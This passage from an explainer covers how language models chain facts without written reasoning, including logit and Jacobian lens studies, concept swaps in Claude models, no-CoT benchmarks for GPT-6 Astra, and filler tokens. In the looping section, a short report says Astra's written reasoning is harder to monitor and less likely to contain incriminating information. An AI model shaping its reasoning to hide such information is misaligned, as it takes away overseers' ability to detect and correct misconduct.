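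The researchers then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value in questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly. They scored the value by its rank among all the tokens the lens could return (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) and took the highest score across the layers. Most scores were either low or high, with 82% below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In the translation task, the opposite of the word almost always appeared before its Spanish translation, while in the film task the director almost never appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing. Across tasks, the kind of processing was only weakly correlated with whether the model was right (r² = 0.22).

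A better predictor was how simply the input's vector relates to the answer's vector. For each task, the researchers looked for a single matrix W that converts one into the other:

u(answer) ≈ W × e(input)

Here e(input) is the average of the input tokens' starting vectors, and u(answer) is the vector the unembedding uses to score the first token of the answer. They fitted W on 100 examples and tested how well it predicted u(answer) on the rest. The better the fit, the less visible the intermediate value was, and the fit accounted for about half of the variation in visibility between tasks (r² = 0.53). They interpret this to mean that a model answers directly when training has given it a simple route from input to answer, and otherwise works through the steps.

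This correlation comes from about a dozen tasks in one small model, Llama 3 3B, which got too few combined questions right in the other tasks. The measure of fit may also favour tasks whose answers have similar vectors. The vectors for different birth years are probably similar, so a matrix that always predicted a typical year could score well without capturing any link between a film and its director. When Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes, the correlation was weaker (r² = 0.35).

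Direct processing is also hard to establish, because the label means only that the readout found no intermediate value. The model could represent the director in a form that neither method can read. Even when an intermediate value is visible, it may have no effect on the answer. Intermediate values also appeared in many of the questions the model got wrong.

In a preliminary test of whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers patched vectors between tasks that share a first step. For example, they could take the vector in which "practical" was most visible while the model translated the opposite of "philosophical" into German, and insert it while the model translated the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish. On average, such patches sharply lowered the original answer's score and slightly raised the score of the intended new answer, here the Spanish word for "practical". The score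 of the first task's answer, here the German word for "practical", also rose, so the vector must have carried more than the intermediate value. The effects were smaller for questions about companies, their headquarters and their chief executives.

### Real questions without shortcuts

Readouts and patches show what happens inside a model on particular questions, but a model that has seen the subject and answer together can answer correctly without the middle step. Biran and colleagues' filter catches only some of these cases. For example, a model may fail to connect "Imagine" with Yoko Ono when the question leaves out the word "performer", yet still benefit from that association on the full question.

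In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) screened the training text to exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together. They also excluded questions that a model could guess, then tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232. When the intermediate answer was a country, the best models combined facts they knew in over 80% of cases. When it was a year, as in a question about who hosted the Olympics in the year someone was born, they did so in about 6%.

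The success with countries is good evidence that models can combine real facts without an association between subject and answer. The failure with years is evidence against a single, general ability to chain facts, since such an ability should work for both. The search is the weak point. Most of the models' training data is unpublished, so the researchers had to search other large collections of text instead, and they could check the full training data only for OLMo, an open model. Even a complete search could miss a document that refers to the subject or the answer by another name. The test also measures only answers, so it doesn't show how the successful models found them.

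### Invented facts

Researchers who use invented facts don't need to search the training data. Balesni and colleagues taught four models, including GPT-4o, about invented couples. The models knew the separate facts but could combine them only when they wrote out their reasoning. Their training had included combined questions, with answers, for 450 other invented couples, and they had seen each question in 30 different wordings, so lack of practice with such questions does not explain the failure.

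Layer order does not explain the result either. If the models had stored the invented facts in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order by luck, and accuracy would have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. The model still did no better than chance. In another experiment, they additionally trained it to represent the intermediate person in layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

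The models did better in three other settings. In one, they were trained on documents that contained both facts about a couple. This is weak evidence of chaining, because a model also learns a direct link between Russ and the city of Showing from a document that mentions one and later the other. In another, the prompt contained both facts, among facts about ten other couples. Attention heads can find both facts there, so the model doesn't need to remember either.

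The most informative setting combined an invented first fact with a real second one. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the statement that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, which is clearly above chance but far below what its recall of the separate facts would allow. No text could have linked this invented person to Odersky, so the model must have combined the two facts internally.

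Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. They suggest that the failures arise because a model has to use the intermediate value as both an output and an input. It learns to produce "Hay" when it learns who Russ is married to, but to start from "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. The internal vector that produces the name may not be usable for looking up a fact. Writing the name out solves the problem because the model can then read it as input.

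### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported a detailed version of this explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a model small enough to study closely. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up symbols. One fact might be that relation 7 leads from symbol 12 to symbol 90. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step chains. Every fact appeared in training on its own, but 5% never appeared in a chain.

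The model eventually answered new chains perfectly when both facts had appeared in other chains. Later in training, it also improved on chains where only the second fact had appeared in other chains. When the second fact had never appeared in a chain, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, even though the model could recall that fact correctly on its own.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the upper layers learn. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate value, and the upper layers have to use it to look up a second fact. The upper layers learn to look up only the facts that training required as a second step. As evidence, the researchers found that a single matrix could convert layer 5's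 vector into the final layer's almost perfectly for single facts, but noticeably less well for two-step questions.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. They further trained only the upper layers on the facts that had never appeared in chains, presenting each fact as internal vectors instead of symbols. This greatly improved accuracy on the chains the model had failed, although the model had still never been trained on a chain containing those facts.

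They also trained a looped version, so that the layers that look up the first fact could also look up the second. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second fact had never appeared in a chain, and 84% when neither had. A looped model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases. Looping does roughly the same thing as back-patching, but during training rather than afterwards. It also teaches the model to represent an intermediate value in a form that its lower layers can use.

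This account fits the otherwise puzzling results with invented facts. When both facts about a couple were invented, the second had never served as a second step. When the second fact was real, the model's original training probably included many texts that required it to identify Scala in some other way and then recall its creator. If the account is right, the reverse combination should fail, and a model that learned an invented fact about Scala should be unable to use it to answer a question about the language Odersky created. Balesni and colleagues did not test this. The difference between countries and years may have a similar cause, if training text requires a model to identify a country and then recall something about it more often than it requires the same for a year.

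This remains a hypothesis for large models. Zhang and colleagues generated all their training data, so they know exactly which facts appeared in which chains, but nobody has that record for a model trained on ordinary text. A large model may also store the same fact in several layers, in which case it would not fail as completely as an 8-layer network.

### How much training two-step reasoning takes

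If silent chaining depends on practice, ordinary text may provide that practice slowly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of filtered web text. He tested them on what he calls arguably the simplest two-step question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and matches three more people to them by shared birth year. The model must then say when someone in the second group was born. The names and years are random, so guessing among the three years gives the right answer a third of the time.

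When the prompt contained only the statements and the question, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were correct about half the time. All the other models, including smaller transformers and several alternatives to the transformer, stayed within five percentage points of guessing. The larger transformers lost most of their advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed the statements with 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet every model answered at least 99% of one-step questions correctly with the same short prompts. The models therefore had difficulty combining the statements. Changing the wording or asking about something other than birth years made little difference.

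Because the names and years are random and the facts are in the prompt, neither memorized answers nor missing knowledge can affect the result. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about the order in which a model stores its own facts. It also applies only to models with no further training after their initial training on web text. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size, answered some two-step questions from facts in the prompt in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, but Meta had trained it further to follow instructions. It had probably also been trained on far more text, since by Allen-Zhu's figures the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as his models. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn the skill, and much larger ones such as GPT-6 Astra now chain several facts without writing out the steps.

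## Unspoken intermediate steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and a value it shows may not affect the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) presents a readout that works earlier in the network and a way to swap a value it finds for another. The researchers tested both mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

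### The Jacobian lens

A vector in a middle layer affects the model's output through a long series of nonlinear steps, but the effect of a small enough change to the vector is roughly proportional to the change. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions. Each entry gives how much one number in the final layer's vector changes per unit of change in one number in the middle layer's vector.

To build the lens, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. They calculated how a small change at each position would affect the final vector at that position and at every later one, then averaged the results. This gives one matrix for each layer:

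J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t), over all passages and all positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position t in the chosen layer, and z(t′) is the residual stream at position t′ in the final layer. In practice, the researchers usually stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer can add noise. To read a particular vector h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own output step:

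lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The norm step rescales the vector, W is the unembedding, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that this internal state tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Without J, the formula would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general tendency to say a word with the way that prompt uses the concept. In a question about legs, for example, slightly more "spider" in the vector might raise the score of "8". In a story it might raise the score of "web", and in many other texts it might raise the score of "spider" itself a few words later. Averaging over many unrelated passages dilutes the effects specific to one context and keeps the tendency to say "spider".

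Including later positions also matters, because an intermediate value is rarely the next word. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out that versions of the lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the researchers' tests. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

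The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but each matrix is trained to predict the model's final output, so the lens tends to show the answer too early. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. On a question with the intermediate value Mars and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 on. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars", but before layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "vah".

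An independent explainer, *J-Space* (2026), gives a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that most directly raises that token's score. The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of lens vectors could reproduce any activity at all. The researchers therefore allow only short mixtures:

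h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ + remainder

The v's are lens vectors, the c's are nonnegative amounts, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all points that such short mixtures can reach. The limit is 25 because, in a typical case, adding more lens vectors improved the fit no more than adding random directions did. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the rest appears to concern grammar and bookkeeping, such as whether a number is the first digit of a page range.

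Several active vectors can describe the same thing, so 25 of them do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at once across all layers, and one or two in a single layer. The readouts are useful only between about layers 38 and 92. Earlier ones are mostly noise, and later ones show the next word.

### Swapping spider for ant

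To answer "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider and then recall its number of legs. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream. If a is the amount of "spider" and b the amount of "ant", the new vector is:

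new h = h + (b − a) × v(spider) + (a − b) × v(ant)

If the amounts are 5 and 1, for instance, the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 units of "ant". The two lens vectors are not at right angles, so the researchers calculate a and b together to avoid counting their overlap twice. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. When they made this swap at every token position, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

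Swaps also changed a planned rhyme and an answer in Chinese. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with one ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In another test, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long".

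Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps work on 50 two-step questions, replacing each real intermediate value with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures are stronger evidence than the single swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but all the intermediate values were single tokens, which suits the lens.

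### Other explanations for the swaps

A swap could work without any second step if the lens vector for "spider" already partly encoded "8" and the one for "ant" partly encoded "6". Nanda describes a related possibility for questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might combine a general association with France and the fact that the question asks for a capital, and get Paris without first identifying France. In either case, swapping the intermediate value would amount to swapping the answer, so it should take effect at about the same depth as swapping the answer itself.

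In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate value took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate value before it has worked out the answer, and Nanda accepts this as evidence against both alternatives.

Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, so the researchers also tested whether the model relies on the J-space in particular. They found the direction for each intermediate value without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variation, and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

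Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, about the same as swapping the lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder, which was by far the larger part, did so in only 28%. Even that effect seems to pass through the J-space, because the remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept into them.

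The 6% is slightly harder to interpret than the other figures because holding the coordinates in place blocks the new concept but also keeps the original one active, so the swapped remainder competes with it. The comparison between 61% and 28% does not have this problem and is enough to show that a small part of the activity has most of the effect on the answer.

### One swap, many questions

If "France" is a shared intermediate value, any later step that needs a country should be able to use it. The researchers tested this by replacing that value with "China" in the same way on prompts that ask for different facts. The capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese, and the continent from Europe to Asia. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the swap should have changed at most one answer if the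 model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and twelve possible swaps, for a total of 192 trials. The intended answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. *J-Space* presents this as meaningful evidence that later steps reuse the concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer.

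Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. The other 34 successes were for months and animals, mostly months. A failed swap usually raised the intended answer somewhat but left the original answer in first place. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

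Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the result with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the success with countries doesn't extend to all concepts. A test based only on countries would have suggested a far more general mechanism.

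### From 21 to 42 to 49

Larger numbers can still appear as intermediate values. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither word appeared in the copied text.

A longer calculation shows the order of the steps more clearly. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The steps are 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. None of the three results is visible in roughly the first third of the network. They then rise together in the rankings and separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. About eight layers later 42 reaches first place, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

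The researchers checked this timing with a patching test that did not use the lens. To change 21 to another value, they averaged the model's activity over many prompts where the first step gives 21 and over many where it gives the other value, then added the difference between the averages to one layer at a time. Adding it around layer 71 changed the final answer as expected, but adding it in earlier or later layers had no effect. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. So the model uses each number at about the depth where the lens shows it. Nanda considers this agreement significant support for the lens.

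Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 show that the model treats the intermediate numbers differently. Replacing 42 with 63 favoured the answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap had only pushed the model towards saying 63, or some fixed number associated with it, both replacements would have favoured the same answer.

To trace how the numbers are connected, the researchers built an attribution graph from lens vectors instead of transcoder features. In this graph, 42 receives input from 21 and from "doubled", which suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

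The first addition is much less visible. In the graph, 21 appears already calculated, with some input from 17 but none from 4, and swapping either 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer. Most of the influence on the output also passes through activity that cannot be labeled with the lens. The graph therefore shows the results of the steps better than the steps themselves, and it does not show how the model adds 4 and 17.

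Nanda describes the lens as a tool for finding a model's variables, not its algorithms. Researchers can learn something about an operation by changing a variable and watching the result, as they did with "doubled", but they need other methods to see how the model carries it out. One option is to apply the lens to the network's fixed parts instead of its activity, as Gurnee and colleagues did for a transcoder feature that is active when a sum ends in 95. On the feature's input side, the lens showed numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. On the output side, the lens showed numbers ending in 95, with nearby numbers suppressed. The feature combines an exact last digit with a rough size, much like the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

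### Flexible and automatic processing

A model does not use the J-space for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages that never state which language they are in, and asked it to perform different tasks with them. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

When asked for the passage's language, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and for the country's old currency it gave the franc instead of the peseta. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

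The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, although only some of them depended on it. In the others, the lens found a value that the model didn't use for the task. The passage stayed the same throughout, so the model could have recovered the right language from it when asked to name an author, but it used the swapped value instead.

The line-length experiment gave a different pattern. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal width, a model must track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the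 number, the model answered F, for "forty", and the swap changed the answer to S, for "sixty". The results were similar across eleven passages.

The model therefore seems to hold the count in a form suited to breaking lines, and to put the count into the J-space when a question requires the model to report it or use it in another way. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind of use automatic and the second flexible. A new combination of familiar tasks often needs flexible use, because the model has to pass a value between steps that it may never have seen together in training.

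The distinction is not yet precise enough to predict results. The researchers chose tasks where it seemed clear, and they say they can't tell in advance whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it would be circular to say that a task doesn't depend on the J-space because it is automatic.

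One experiment shows that a model can use the same concept differently at different depths. The researchers gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different country. Removing the vector from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say France in either case. The earlier layers seem to provide information the model needs to rule France out, while the later ones help it produce the word.

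### Removing the J-space

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position. They kept vectors for words already among the model's top ten next-token predictions, so that the test would affect reasoning more than immediate output. When they removed vectors across the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The same kind of ablation had much less effect on most next-token predictions in ordinary text.

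Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a review was positive, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. It did much worse at summarizing, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. On these tasks, it performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

These results broadly, but not perfectly, fit the distinction between flexible and automatic processing. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet performance also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. One possible reason is that the ablation spares only words the model is about to say next, so it could remove an answer or a planned rhyme that the model would have written a few tokens later. *J-Space* also notes that stronger ablations can make the model's writing less coherent, so some of the losses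 may reflect general disruption.

The most useful comparison for multi-step reasoning uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a model answering directly has to carry intermediate values such as 21 and 42 in its internal activity, while one that writes them down can read them back from the text, as with "John Lennon". Both conditions use the same problems, so the difference can't be due to ablation destroying the model's knowledge of arithmetic.

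### Concepts the lens misses

The lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. When the intermediate value was photosynthesis, the lens showed only "phot". In tests with longer words, both its readings and its swaps were much less reliable.

The researchers built an alternative for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activity at the end of passages written so that the word would naturally come next, then adjusted for what the passages for all words had in common. With this "template lens", they could read "photosynthesis" as a whole word. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The lens worked about equally well for short and long words. However, it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the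 tuned lens does, and it can find only words chosen in advance.

Even a complete vocabulary would not show how concepts fit together. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which concept belongs to which, and this would matter if the prompt mentioned two animals. Gurnee and colleagues say that a model may organize its concepts in ways that a list of words cannot capture. They also found readings that they could not interpret at all.

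The lens shows little in the first third of the network, and the researchers don't know whether the model has no such concepts there or represents them in a form the lens can't read. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They can show that a question about line length brings the count into the J-space, but not which components do this.

### A partial replication

Anthropic released code for the lens, and Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. They built their lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000, which should make little difference, since ten worked almost as well in Anthropic's tests. The other invited commentaries are mostly about consciousness, though Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

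Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results varied between tasks. The lens found intermediate concepts in prompts in other languages and prompts with spelling mistakes, and swaps worked in the multilingual case. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect, and changing the concept it was about to name had a weak one. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

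On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate value seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better. We would expect this if the model linked France and Paris directly, without using one to find the other. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two steps. The replication supports the lens as a way to read concepts inside a model, but it doesn't reproduce the evidence from Claude that a model uses an unspoken first fact to look up a second.

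## Longer chains without written reasoning

The question about the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death comes from a January 2026 dataset for testing how many facts a model can chain before it writes anything. Every question starts from a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a famous person's age at death. The next step uses that number to identify something else, such as a US state by its order of admission to the Union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A third step may be to find the state's flower or the winner's birthday. For example, one three-step question is about the flower of the state whose place in the order of admission equals Pushkin's age at death.

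The steps are unrelated to one another, so the training text is unlikely to link the subject directly to the answer. Giving the most common answer to every question of one type would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids steps that a model could skip by treating a phrase as a name. For example, "the 17th US president" is so often used to refer to Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday may need only one step.

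Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini and Opus figures include help from filler tokens, which were the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's results are slightly less certain than the others because users can't turn off its reasoning. The test counted any response with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

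Language models are much better at adding two facts than at using the sum to look up a third. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 86% of questions about the sum of two facts, such as uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right 7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops. A model can recall the two facts at the same time and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

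Recalling facts is also harder than finding them in the prompt. When the prompt included a table of possible answers for each step and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and over 75% of the four-step ones. With the tables, the model only has to match strings of text, so it doesn't matter which layers store the facts.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

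OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each of the 24 new prompts described in the first section was run at least 20 times each on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 540 samples per model. Both models were instructed to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of the prompts are versions of the question that leads from Belgrade's airport to an inventor's surname, the number of letters in it, and an element. Each starts further back in the chain than the one before. The shortest starts with Belgrade, while the next describes it only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, so the model has to identify the city first. The longest starts with Albert Einstein's birth city.

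| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's 70% on the Danube question is far too high to come from guessing. The 20% on the longest version is less convincing, because most surnames have between four and ten letters, and a model that guessed a plausible length would be right about one time in seven. The percentages also come from repeated runs of single questions, so they measure how reliably Astra answers these four questions and are weaker evidence about other questions of the same length.

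Another prompt asked the models to identify the grain that sake is made from, take its first three letters, and name the best-known physicist whose first name begins with them. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. Astra was still right every time when the question identified the drink only by describing a country's flag. Both models always failed a cipher puzzle in which they had to work out the code from one solved example and then decode a new message. The result doesn't show whether they failed to find the code or to apply it.

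The author roughly summarizes the results as showing that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra may have used shortcuts to skip some steps, though the author thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports similar results on a broader set of 37 benchmarks, which Astra had to answer without written reasoning. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps, Astra was right every time, compared with 63% of the time for the earlier GPT-5.5. If the prompt supplies the entries to look up, as the task's name suggests, this fits the finding that models can follow longer chains when they don't have to recall the facts. On a test of causal reasoning, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 44%. However, Astra solved only 31% of sudoku problems and 15% of KenKen puzzles,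 which are number grids with arithmetic clues.

The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Their estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is fragile because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. To compensate, they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them. On the short-answer tasks, this lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved gave 9 minutes instead.

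A model's time horizon also poorly predicts how many steps it can chain. Someone who knew all the relevant facts could probably answer the Einstein question in under two minutes, but Astra usually failed it.

### Looping as an explanation

The person who wrote the 24 prompts suggests that Astra's gains may come from looping, because a looped model can find an intermediate value on one run through its layers and use it on the next to look up a fact stored in the early layers. The model also passes a whole vector from one run to the next, which can carry much more information than one written token.

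The experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the general idea, since looping let their small model use facts as second steps even when it had never practiced them in that role. But Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, including their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra does not mention looping. According to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, an online guide, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the press reports about Astra confused and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

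That statement is compatible with looping, because running all of a model's layers twice only doubles its depth. But it does make depth alone a less likely explanation, given how poorly GPT-4 did on two-step questions. If looping is responsible, the main benefit may be a second chance to use the same stored facts. Alternatively, Astra may simply be a more capable model. The person who wrote the prompts says this is how OpenAI explains the gains, but objects that it doesn't identify what allows the extra steps. A version of Astra trained without looping would test the looping explanation directly, but only OpenAI could make one.

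OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When a model answers without written reasoning, researchers can examine only its internal activity, and outside researchers can examine that activity only in open models.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as dots, placed between a question and its answer. They give a model extra positions at which to compute. The model applies all its layers at every position, and attention heads can read from earlier positions, so the model can process a question at many positions in parallel.

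Filler tokens such as dots do not allow a longer sequence of steps, because information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones, however many positions are added. Unlike a written intermediate value, a dot does not carry any of the model's results back to the first layer.

Early tests found no benefit from filler in commercial models, and in 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman needed specialized training to teach small transformers to use it. Recent large models benefit without such training. For example, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to 89%. However, counting to 10 lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers.

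Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens at the filler positions in two very large open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 without → with filler | Kimi K2 without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
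| Find a letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In one problem from the equations task, the model has to double 50 to get 100, subtract 21 to get 79, double that to get 158, and subtract 29 to get 129. The prompt also defines other variables that don't affect the answer. The names and numbers are random, so the model can't have memorized the answer. Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version because the original left too little room to measure an improvement.

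Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the tasks. We would expect this if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since attention heads can't read later text.

Counting corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers on adding two facts, but the net gain was small, so counting must also have made a fair number of right answers wrong. The effect also doesn't hold for all large models. Qwen 3 480B improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

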